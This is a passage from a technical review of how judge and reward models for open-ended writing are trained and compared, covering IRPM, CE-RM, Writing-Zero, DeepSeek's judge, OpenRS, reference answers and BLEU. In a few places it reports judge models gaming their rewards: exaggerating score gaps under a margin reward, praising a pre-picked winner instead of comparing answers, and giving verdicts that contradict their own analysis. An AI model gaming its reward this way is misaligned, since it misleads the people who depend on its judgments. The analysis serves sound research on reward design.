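The pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle changes in content and avoid stylistic bias. IRPM did better on JudgeBench, which contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their averages were nearly equal, so the pairwise format had little overall advantage on these benchmarks.

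IRPM's scores were coarse, and the two answers tied in 8.2% of cases. Averaging eight scores for each answer reduced the ties to 0.47% and raised IRPM's average over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4. This is close to the 81.8 of J1, the strongest pairwise judge in the comparison, but the averaging takes eight times as many evaluations.

In reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues compared IRPM with a pairwise method that judges each of eight rollouts against four opponents, which takes 32 comparisons per prompt. IRPM takes eight evaluations. With IRPM as the reward model, a small Qwen2.5 model improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, a larger gain than with the pairwise method. Compared with RM-R1, another pairwise judge, IRPM took 22 more hours to train but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning. However, IRPM needed four scores per answer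 to surpass RM-R1's result. MMLU-Pro also has correct answers, so these results are little evidence of how well IRPM would work for essays or poems.

#### CE-RM

A pointwise judge can treat two answers unfairly if it writes different criteria for each. It might grade one short story on its dialogue and another on its plot. To avoid this, CE-RM, a judge with 4 billion parameters, writes its criteria from the prompt alone. It then applies the same criteria to every answer and scores each from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

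Hu and colleagues first used an existing model, Qwen3-Max, to compare criteria shared across a prompt's answers with criteria the model wrote separately for each answer. Shared criteria improved its accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two answers per prompt, 1.0 point on one with four, and 1.5 points on one with six. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the pattern is encouraging for reinforcement learning, where a group often has eight or more answers.

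The training data came from a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. Hu and colleagues selected pairs that the untrained 4-billion-parameter model often misjudged, balanced the task types, and had Qwen3-Max write three sets of criteria for each prompt. They kept a pair only if at least one set led to the right order in every evaluation, which left about 5,700 pairs. Before reinforcement learning, the judge learned the format by imitating about 2,200 of Qwen3-Max's evaluations.

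During reinforcement learning, the judge writes four sets of criteria for a prompt, then evaluates each of the two answers twice under every set. Suppose that under one set the preferred answer scores 8 and 6.5, and the rejected one scores 7 and 6. The preferred answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so this set of criteria gets a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the preferred answer 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both of the rejected answer's scores, and the one that gave it 6.5 gets 0.5. These rewards train the judge both to write criteria that separate good answers from bad ones and to apply them.

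Hu and colleagues then used CE-RM to train Qwen3-8B on 50,000 prompts with GRPO. Its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where a strong language model judges the answers, rose from 14.4 to 49.1. Training with a version of CE-RM without shared criteria raised the score to 39.9, and training with CompassJudger1-32B, a pointwise judge eight times larger, raised it to 39.4. This is strong evidence that pointwise scores can improve a policy on open-ended tasks, and that shared criteria help.

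Hu and colleagues suggest that the pairwise format is a main reason why judges with good benchmark results often disappoint in reinforcement learning. But they didn't train a policy with a pairwise judge, so their experiment can't confirm this or show that pointwise scoring is better than comparison.

### Giving comparisons a common scale

A developer can also keep the comparisons and add a scale afterwards. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) do this for search engines in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, comparing documents that might answer a query. For each query, a judge repeatedly compares documents in batches of ten, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into tournament scores. The judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about every document. The easiest is whether the topic is related to the query, a harder one is whether the document answers the query directly, and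 the hardest is whether it covers the topic in depth.

These questions work like an exam that all the documents take, whatever the query. Item response theory, the statistical method that puts students who sat different versions of a test on one scale, then links the tournaments:

P(document passes question) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(τθ + α − β)))

θ is the document's tournament score. β is the difficulty of the question, and γ measures how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for every query. τ and α belong to the query and stretch and shift its tournament scores until they fit the answers to the five questions. The calibrated score is τθ + α. The question about a direct answer has a difficulty of 0.71, so a document with a calibrated score of 0.71 has a 50% chance of passing it, whatever the query.

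Calibration never changes the order of the documents within a query, because τ is always positive, but it makes scores from different queries comparable. Schmidt and colleagues had 46 annotators grade documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after it. The annotators' questions were designed to resemble the judge's, which probably helped.

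The tournament was still useful because many documents had identical answers to all five questions, and the tournament could rank them. Three other language models compared the resulting top-ten lists with lists based only on the questions. When they had a preference, they chose the tournament's lists 81 to 99% of the time.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the calibrated result as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they tested it only on search. Calibration alone would not change the advantages in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes α and dividing by the standard deviation removes τ. If the developer left out the division, calibration would give larger advantages to prompts whose answers really differ than to prompts whose answers are nearly equal, as in the crowded group of travel plans.

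### Choosing a format

M1's method compares each rollout with one reference, so eight rollouts need only eight judgments, the same number as scoring them separately and far fewer than comparing every pair. A judge may well recognize the better of two endings without a stable idea of what separates a 7 from an 8. Comparison is therefore a reasonable default for a short story or a speech, especially late in training or when the judge is weaker than the policy.

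Pointwise scoring works better when a task has explicit requirements. If a reply to a customer has to name the refund deadline, explain the delay and offer a next step, a judge can check each point, and the developer can see which ones the policy keeps missing. Pointwise scoring also suits large groups of answers with no good reference to compare them against, and the early part of training, when answers differ enough for noisy scores to separate them.

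Some tasks need both comparison and scoring, such as MiniMax's selection of office work for M2 to imitate. Pairwise comparisons can find the best spreadsheet, but it can still fail a rubric if its figures are wrong.

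## How is a model trained to compare answers?

MiniMax says little about how it trained M1's judge, but other developers have published their methods, and most of these check the judge's choices against human preferences. A program can't tell whether a eulogy is good, but it can tell whether a judge comparing two eulogies picked the one people preferred. That preference serves as a label, so developers can train the judge with the kind of reinforcement learning they use for mathematics.

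The judge is then itself trained as a policy. It writes several judgments of the same pair, a program compares each verdict with the label, and GRPO reinforces the judgments whose verdict matches it. IRPM and CE-RM apply this method to judges that score one answer at a time, whereas a pairwise judge reads both answers together. In both cases, the label only records which answer some people chose.

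### The Writing-Zero judge

Jia and colleagues trained their judge of creative writing on preference pairs collected inside Alibaba, mostly in Chinese. The full collection had about 200,000 pairs, including 30,000 on writing. They trained a number-only reward model on the whole collection, rescored the writing pairs with it, and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and well above the rejected one. This probably removed many labelling mistakes, but it also removed close calls and favoured labels the number-only model already agreed with.

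The judge started as Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so it first needed example judgments. Jia and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each of 1,000 pairs in both orders, and kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the label. They then trained the judge to imitate the 1,000 written judgments of the 500 remaining pairs.

Reinforcement learning came next. Guided by some general principles of good writing, the judge writes more specific ones for the request, then a critique and two scores from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed. If S_c is the score of the text people chose and S_r the score of the one they rejected, the accuracy reward is:

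R_acc = 1 if S_c > S_r, 0 if S_c = S_r, −1 if S_c < S_r

A margin term shrinks the reward when the judge gets the order right by less than 2 points:

R_acc = (S_c − S_r) / 2 if 0 < S_c − S_r < 2

The format reward checks that the scores are in range:

R_format = 1 if both scores are between 0 and 10, −1 otherwise

Suppose the judge writes four judgments of two wedding toasts:

| Chosen toast | Rejected toast | R_acc | Advantage |
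|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 6.0 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 6.0 | 6.5 | −1 | −1.52 |

The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.74. Jia and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the accuracy and format rewards. If they add the two, the format reward makes no difference here because all four judgments earn it.

Jia and colleagues added the margin term to make the judge more sensitive to fine differences, but it also encourages the judge to exaggerate them. If the judge has a 60% chance of being right about a close pair, claiming a gap of 2 points earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A gap of 1 point earns 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, and a tie earns 0. So the judge does best by claiming a gap of at least 2 points, however close the texts are. The reward stops growing at 2 points, which may be why training didn't collapse, as it did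 when Song and colleagues rewarded ever larger gaps. The exaggeration does little harm later, because the writer's reward depends only on which text scored higher.

#### Why training stopped early

The judge learns nothing about accuracy from a pair if its judgments of that pair are all right or all wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore discarded such pairs and sampled new ones until they had a full batch. As the judge became more consistent, the share of discarded pairs rose above 95%, so collecting 100 useful pairs meant judging more than 2,000, several times each. Training became so slow that the team stopped it, although the judge's accuracy on test pairs hadn't clearly levelled off.

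The discard rate doesn't show how many of the discarded pairs the judge always got right and how many it always got wrong. The choice of training data may have made the problem worse, since a judge soon gets clear-cut pairs right every time.

The finished judge was only slightly better than a coin toss on two in-house test sets of Chinese writing:

| Judge | Cultural and creative writing | Everyday writing | RewardBench |
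|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero's pairwise judge | 57.5% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| In-house number-only model | 64.7% | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.4% | 56.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 46.8% | 84.2% |

The creative set has 1,036 pairs and the everyday set 831, so chance could move these figures by about 3 percentage points either way. The judge's lead over Claude on everyday writing is too large to be explained by chance, but the judge and Skywork's public reward model are indistinguishable on both sets. The in-house number-only model was clearly better, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its much larger training set, but the writing model they trained with the pairwise judge did better on their own writing test.

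RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, where the better answer is often easier to identify. Jia and colleagues see the 87.4% score on RewardBench as a sign that training on Chinese writing carried over to other tasks. But they don't report Qwen3-32B-Base's score before training, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older model of the same size, scores 86.5% without any training as a judge. Most of the 87.4% may therefore come from the model's general ability.

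### DeepSeek's judge for any number of answers

The Writing-Zero judge adapts a method that DeepSeek developed for all kinds of requests. DeepSeek's judge also writes its own principles and then a critique, but it scores every answer in the prompt, however many there are, with a whole number from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call this method pointwise because each answer gets its own score, although the judge sees all the answers together.

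The judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer with the best label, and −1 otherwise. Suppose people preferred the second of three answers. Scores of 6, 8 and 7 earn 1, while scores of 7, 8 and 8 earn −1, because a tie for the highest score doesn't count. If the prompt contains a single answer, labelled right or wrong, the score has to match the label. Liu and colleagues keep the format intact without a format reward by penalizing the judge more heavily for moving away from the model it started as.

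To create the examples that the judge imitates before reinforcement learning, the researchers had untrained models judge each case several times. They discarded wrong judgments and cases that a model always got right. Because every attempt failed on some cases, they also sampled judgments with the best answer revealed in the prompt. This produced more examples, but some were worse because a model given the best answer can name it without doing the analysis.

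Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the average score over four collections of benchmarks:

| Version of the judge | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.9 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without the selected examples | 68.7 |
| Full method without written principles | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points after imitation and 2.6 points without it (from 66.1 to 68.7), so the selected examples help but aren't essential. The written principles made the largest difference.

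DeepSeek's judge, trained with the full method, averaged 69.9 across the benchmarks, slightly above the 68.6 of a Bradley-Terry model trained on compatible data. Some individual benchmarks showed large differences, in both directions. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on PPE Preference, which records people's choices between chatbot answers, by 68.3 to 64.7. DeepSeek's judge scored higher on RMB, by 69.0 to 57.9. Sampling several judgments and combining them raised the judge's average further.

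### Which pairs to train on

In *Think-J*, a later Alibaba project, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) selected their starting examples by the opposite rule from Writing-Zero's. They had the judge try each of 10,000 carefully checked preference pairs three times and kept the pairs it got wrong at least once. After they removed near-duplicates and doubtful labels, 707 pairs remained. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the judge to imitate.

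Imitating these 707 hard, well-explained examples alone raised Llama-3-8B's RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%. Further training on HelpSteer2, a public preference set, raised it to 84.1%, so the 707 examples produced about half of the total gain. *Think-J* doesn't test 707 easy pairs for comparison, so the benefit could also come from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also trained several kinds of judge from the same models on the same data. With Llama-3-8B and HelpSteer2, a Bradley-Terry model scored 83.9%, about the same as Think-J's 84.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored only 77.3%, compared with 85.3% for Think-J. The benefit of written reasoning varied a lot with the starting model. The paper reports the better result from two training methods. Only one of them rewards the judge for new judgments as it writes them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of that kind of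 reinforcement learning.

Judges built for creative writing also rely on imitation. *UniCreative* (2026) calls supervised training on preference data crucial for stabilizing its judge's reasoning, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a story judge on examples of reasoning before applying GRPO.

### ByteDance's yes-or-no judge

A pairwise judge can compare answers without writing reasons. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a method from the Chinese company ByteDance in which the judge reads a question and two answers, then predicts a single word, "yes" or "no", for whether one answer is better than the other. The researchers trained the judge on 261,760 human-labelled comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct word, so a probability of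 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22 and a probability of 0.4 gives about 0.92.

Every pair of answers appears in both orders in the same training batch, and an extra loss term penalizes the judge when its two predictions differ. For example, if the judge gives answer A a 0.8 probability of being better in one order and 0.6 in the other, the term has a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.004 to the loss.

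The policy's reward uses the same format. The judge compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer in both orders, and the reward is the new answer's average probability of winning, here 0.7. Xu and colleagues call the reference answer "ground truth", but it is the best of several samples from the policy's starting version, and the policy can beat it.

The older method, a Bradley-Terry model, learns from pairs of answers but then scores answers one at a time. The pairwise judge avoids this mismatch by comparing pairs both in training and in use. Its reward also distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one, which M1's three possible rewards can't do. The reward levels off as the policy's answers become more likely to win. An answer with a 0.95 chance of winning can gain at most another 0.05 in reward, so the policy gets little extra reward for continuing to exaggerate the features the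 judge favors.

On test pairs similar to the training data, the pairwise judge chose the preferred answer 69.5% of the time, against 65.8% for a pointwise model. On less familiar prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. But the pairwise judge had an advantage because it judged each pair twice, once in each order. With a single judgment per pair, it still did better than the pointwise model on the familiar pairs, at about 68.4%. On the unfamiliar pairs, it did better in one order (74.4%) and slightly worse in the other (70.5%).

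### Editing the principles instead of the judge

Alibaba's writing group later stopped training its judge. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenRS, which uses an ordinary language model as the judge and puts all the effort into writing its instructions. They argue that training a judge on noisy preferences can teach it shortcuts and weaken its general ability to evaluate. Training also leaves the standards in the model's parameters, where nobody can read or correct them.

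OpenRS begins by listing the important differences between two answers. The judge then writes criteria that fit those differences, gives each a weight, and scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). A program outside the model computes the result:

s = (w_1 v_1 + … + w_K v_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

Here v_k is the verdict on criterion k, w_k is its weight, and K is the number of criteria. For example, a judge might compare two letters apologizing to a neighbour for a noisy party. The first promises to end parties by eleven, while the second is warmer but promises nothing. If the judge gives the concrete promise a weight of 5 and a verdict of 2, and warmth a weight of 3 and a verdict of −1, the result is (10 − 3) / 8, or about 0.88 in favour of the first letter. A developer who thinks warmth should count for more can change the judge's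 instructions.

These instructions, which Jia and colleagues call a meta-rubric, contain general principles for choosing and weighting criteria. In each round, a second model produces 32 versions of the meta-rubric by adding, deleting or rewriting principles. The judge uses each version to compare the answers in about 2,000 pairs that people have labelled, and the four most accurate versions go into the next round. The second model is also trained by reinforcement learning, but it receives only the accuracy figures and never the pairs, so it is hard for it to write principles that fit particular examples.

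So OpenRS still learns from human preferences, but the lessons end up in a text that people can read. Jia and colleagues measured the contribution of each part with Qwen3-235B as the judge:

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference, Chinese part |
|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Without the list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
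| Each answer scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original, unrefined principles | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Writing criteria from the prompt alone helped CE-RM but hurt OpenRS. The results are compatible because CE-RM scores answers separately and needs shared criteria to treat them alike. OpenRS applies the same criteria to both answers in a pair, so its judge can read the answers before choosing the criteria. However, the criteria may then change from one pair to the next. For example, one letter could beat the reference on warmth while another loses to it on concreteness.

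OpenRS did well even with small judges. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as its judge, it averaged 82.6 over four benchmarks. A reward model that was built from the same Qwen3-8B, trained on 26 million preference pairs and outputs only a number averaged 77.6. This is good evidence that careful instructions can replace a lot of training data. Training the judge might still help, but Jia and colleagues didn't test a trained judge inside OpenRS. OpenRS also has to write out differences, criteria and verdicts for every comparison, while ByteDance's judge produces one word.

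### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

In the Writing-Zero and DeepSeek methods, a correct verdict earns the same reward whether the reasons for it are good or poor. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects the reasons models give. In one example, the prompt asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred the second set of advertisements because the first used hashtags, exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second set, and its judgment mentioned the missing name and checked the length. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice, but it praised the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" and gave none of the expert's reasons.

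To reward good reasons, Wang and colleagues used a public collection of preferences in which people had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. During training, another model matched the judge's points with the human ones, allowing each point to match only once. The reward is:

R = R_outcome × AP

R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and a wrong verdict gets no reward even if the judge's reasons match the human ones. AP, or average precision, is higher when the judge lists more of the reasons people gave and lists them earlier. At each match in the judge's list, a program calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth match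 instead, AP is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

The experiment changed only the reward used in training. Adding the reasons raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's score from 75.7 to 82.0 on JudgeBench and from 84.9 to 87.1 on RM-Bench. A 14-billion-parameter judge improved even more on JudgeBench, from 70.0 to 79.1.

When training rewarded only the verdict, the judge's verdicts improved but its reasons got worse. The share of points that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, apparently because the judge had learned to pick a winner and then praise it. With a combined reward for verdict and reasons, the share fell to 0.05%. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own analysis.

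This is the best-controlled result on judge training from 2026, but the benefit for writing was smaller. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, the untrained judge recovered 23.9% of the human reasons. Training on verdicts alone reduced this to 16.8%, whereas the combined reward raised it slightly to 25.3%, so it mostly prevented the decline. The combined reward also requires people to explain their choices, which makes the labels more expensive.

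Other methods also give the judge more to learn from than which answer won. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains its judge to predict a preference from −2 to 2 and whether each answer leaks private information, so every pair supplies three labels. *RM-OPD* (2026) replaces the simple reward with distillation, in which a student judge learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's own written comparisons. This needs no human explanations, but it makes the student's judgments depend on the teacher's standards.

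### What can labels teach when people disagree?

All of these methods except distillation treat the human choice as the right verdict. For writing, another person would often have chosen differently.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, drawing them from a pool of 16 people with at least a master's degree. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, and a common measure called kappa corrects for this: (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts. The researchers deliberately made the pairs hard to compare by keeping only the two best reports for each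 question.

Annotators often disagree about creative writing. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 350 creative-writing comparisons and discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed. Scores are even less consistent than comparisons. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated 100 pieces, and their agreement was 0.232 for craft and 0.036 for originality, where 0 means chance. The average ratings still contained some information, because they correlated with an automated judge's scores at 0.62 for craft and 0.44 for originality.

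#### How accurate could a judge be?

A model trained on experts' labels may exceed the 71.4% agreement between experts, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper bound. Each label is the majority choice of three experts, and a model may predict a majority better than one expert predicts another. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread.

If all experts agree on 42.8% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, two experts agree 71.4% of the time, and even a perfect judge matches the label, the majority vote of three experts, only 71.4% of the time. Two experts also agree 71.4% of the time if each has an 82.7% chance of choosing the more popular report in every pair, but then a judge that always picks the more popular report matches the label about 92% of the time. If the experts choose independently, the limit on how often a judge can match the label is therefore between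 71.4% and about 92%.

Lv and colleagues used their labels to train a model that writes weighted criteria for each research question. The model receives a reward of 1 if a judge applying its criteria scores the preferred report higher, and −1 otherwise. It receives further rewards for correct format and for criteria that another model rates as good. With the trained model's criteria, the judge picked the preferred report in 65.7% of test pairs, compared with 58.5% using criteria from the same model before training. GPT-5 picked it in 59.9% when comparing the reports directly. Training on the labels clearly improved the model, even though the experts often disagreed. However, the limit on accuracy could be well above 71.4%, so the remaining errors aren't necessarily mostly on pairs with no clear winner, as Lv and colleagues suggest they are.

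#### Noise and taste

Random disagreement among readers slows learning but doesn't necessarily misdirect it. If a judge receives a reward of +1 for matching a reader's preference and −1 for not matching it, and 80% of readers prefer one ending to another, picking that ending gives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 over many such pairs. Picking the other gives −0.6, so the rewards still favor the majority's choice despite the occasional contrary label.

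A nearly even split is more troublesome, and what the judge learns from it depends on the training method. Suppose 55% of readers prefer a plain opening to an ornate one. ByteDance's loss is lowest on average when the judge gives the plain opening a probability of 0.55, so the judge can learn that the choice is close. If the judge instead receives a reward of 1 or −1 for its verdict, its average reward is highest when it always picks the plain opening. In reinforcement learning, the policy could then earn a full win for a plain opening even though 45% of readers prefer the ornate one.

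The majority may also depend on who did the labelling. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds large differences between groups of annotators on individual items. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) calls a majority vote a "fragile artifact" of the people sampled when agreement is near chance, and recommends recording how preferences are distributed, including the kinds of reader behind them. Experts disagree too, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as part of what an evaluation should study, not as an error. A judge trained on one label per pair has no way to distinguish careless labelling from a difference in taste.

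Developers can avoid contested pairs by keeping only those the labellers agree on. *Rewarding Creativity* uses several strong language models as labellers and keeps the story pairs on which they agree. Using models is cheap, but they can agree because they share a bias. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* found that model judges, including those that predate reasoning models, strongly favoured text from reasoning models. Filtering by agreement also removes the close calls, which are most of the comparisons the judge will make late in the policy's training.

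## What does a reference answer add to the judgment?

The judge for M1 sees a reference answer beside every rollout, while DeepSeek-V3's reward model for creative writing sees none. A developer who has a reference can use it in at least five ways, and the reward measures something different in each. Suppose a prompt asks for a letter to a landlord who is withholding a deposit, and the developer has one good letter on file:

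| Use of the letter on file | What the reward measures |
|---|---|
| Opponent | Whether the policy's letter is better than the one on file |
| Guide | Which of two letters by the policy is better, with the one on file as an example of good work |
| Anchor | How high the policy's letter scores relative to the one on file |
| Target for similarity | How much wording or content the policy's letter shares with the one on file |
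| Target for likelihood | How probable the letter on file becomes after the policy's reasoning |

M1 and ByteDance's Pairwise-RL use the reference answer as an opponent. The policy can beat a reference used as an opponent or an anchor. If the reward measures similarity to the reference, a perfect copy already earns the highest reward, so the policy gains nothing by writing a better answer. If the reference is a guide, the reward depends on how the prompt tells the judge to use it.

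### A guide beside two other answers

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reference answers as a guide for judges. They had 11 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judge 1,385 pairs of answers from five collections in which people had chosen the better answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

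The main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as an effective and factually correct answer. It has the judge check the facts in both answers against the reference, work out how the reference follows the user's instruction, and consider how closely each answer matches the reference. The judge then picks the answer that follows the instruction better. A second prompt, RefMatch, has the judge decide only which answer is more similar to the reference.

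| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt from earlier work | No | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | No | 73.7% |
| Two earlier prompts that include a reference | Yes | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% |

RefEval beats the plain prompt by 6.8 points, but 1.4 of those points come from better general instructions, which also helped without a reference. The earlier prompts gave the judge a reference but little guidance on using it, and they gained only about 2 points over the same prompts without the reference. So the instructions matter at least as much as the reference.

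The reference also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% of the pairs to 81.4%. Their accuracy rose too, which suggests that they didn't agree more simply because they all copied the quirks of one text.

Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 60.1% with the plain prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 85.2% to 85.9%. Average accuracy rose especially sharply, from 61.7% to 74.9%, on a collection whose creators gave the worse answers an engaging tone or attractive formatting. The reference probably helps by supplying knowledge that a weak judge lacks. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written, RefEval raised its accuracy only from 86.9% to 87.6%, and RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%.

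A better reference can still help a strong judge. One of the researchers corrected 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the answers being compared, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the adversarial collection rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But all 23 were for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so correcting them could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

These results are strong evidence for instruction following in general but weaker evidence for open-ended tasks. Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of one collection, partly because they considered these tasks too subjective. For many of the remaining tasks, such as classifying a text or extracting facts from it, a good reference can largely determine whether an answer is correct.

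### Training with a guided judge

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions for about $40, and the models first learned to imitate them (distillation). Each model then wrote five new answers to every instruction and compared all ten pairs itself, using the reference.

The best and worst of the five answers became a training pair for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Unlike GRPO, DPO does not compute a reward for each answer.

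| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Distillation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Distillation, then judging without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Distillation, then RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Distillation, then the reward model ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

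AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a strong language model to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's. RefEval beat distillation alone by an average of 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard. Most of that gain came from the preference training, since much of it also appeared when the judge had no reference. The reference added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, though Qwen's 2.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. RefEval also did about as well as ArmoRM, a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data.

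The Llama and Qwen models are both small and date from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 was far stronger than either. A policy as good as the model writing its references might gain much less. The reference helped substantially with coding and mathematics, but on creative tasks it helped Qwen much less than Llama.

### An anchor for the scores

A reference can also keep a judge from giving too many answers high scores. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to search the web and write research reports. In an early version, the judge read each report on its own and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. About half the overall scores were close to 1, which made good and poor reports hard to tell apart.

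They next compared each of the agent's reports with a stronger model's report and scored it 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. Early in training, the agent lost nearly every comparison, so almost all its reports scored 0. M1's three-value reward has the same weakness when the reference is far better than anything the policy can write.

In the final version, the judge reads the agent's report and a reference report together and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A program combines the scores into a weighted total J, between 0 and 1, for each report and computes:

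score = J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

A score above 0.5 means that the candidate beat the reference. The program then converts the score into one of five rewards:

| Score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to just under 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to just under 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to just under 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Under 0.425 | 0 |

Suppose the reference has a total of 0.80 and three candidates have 0.76, 0.72 and 0.60. Their scores are about 0.487, 0.474 and 0.429, so they earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All three would have earned 0 under the win-or-lose rule. A report needs about 74% of the reference's total to earn anything.

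The anchor also cancels some of the judge's inconsistency. If a more lenient judge raises both totals by an eighth, from 0.72 and 0.80 to 0.81 and 0.90, the score stays at 0.474. If it instead adds 0.1 to each, the score rises to 0.477, which is enough to reach the next reward level.

Reinforcement learning with this reward substantially improved the agent's results on open-ended benchmarks. But Xie and colleagues describe the two earlier versions only as failed preliminary attempts, without a controlled comparison. The final version also has a finer scale than the first, so the reference may not account for all of the improvement. Once every report in a group beats the reference, all of them earn the maximum of 1, and that part of the reward no longer distinguishes them.

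### Similarity to the reference

A program can compare an answer with the reference without a judge. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures what share of an answer's single words and sequences of two, three and four words also appear in the reference. It lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference, multiplying it by exp(1 − 2), or about 0.37, if the answer is half as long.

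*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on 889 prompts for which users had chosen between two chatbot answers. BLEU scored the users' preferred answer higher just over 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 74.2% of the time with five references. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched the users' choices 76.7% of the time, and always picking the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time.

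They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a reward based on BLEU, which only counts matching words. The model averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 45.9 when trained with the reward model and 40.0 when trained to imitate the references.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result with BLEU. Qwen2.5-7B trained with BLEU averaged 31.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 36.3 for imitation and 37.3 for a reward model. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, since Chang and colleagues trained on prompts where the model's first answers had very low BLEU scores, while Jiang and colleagues drew theirs at random.

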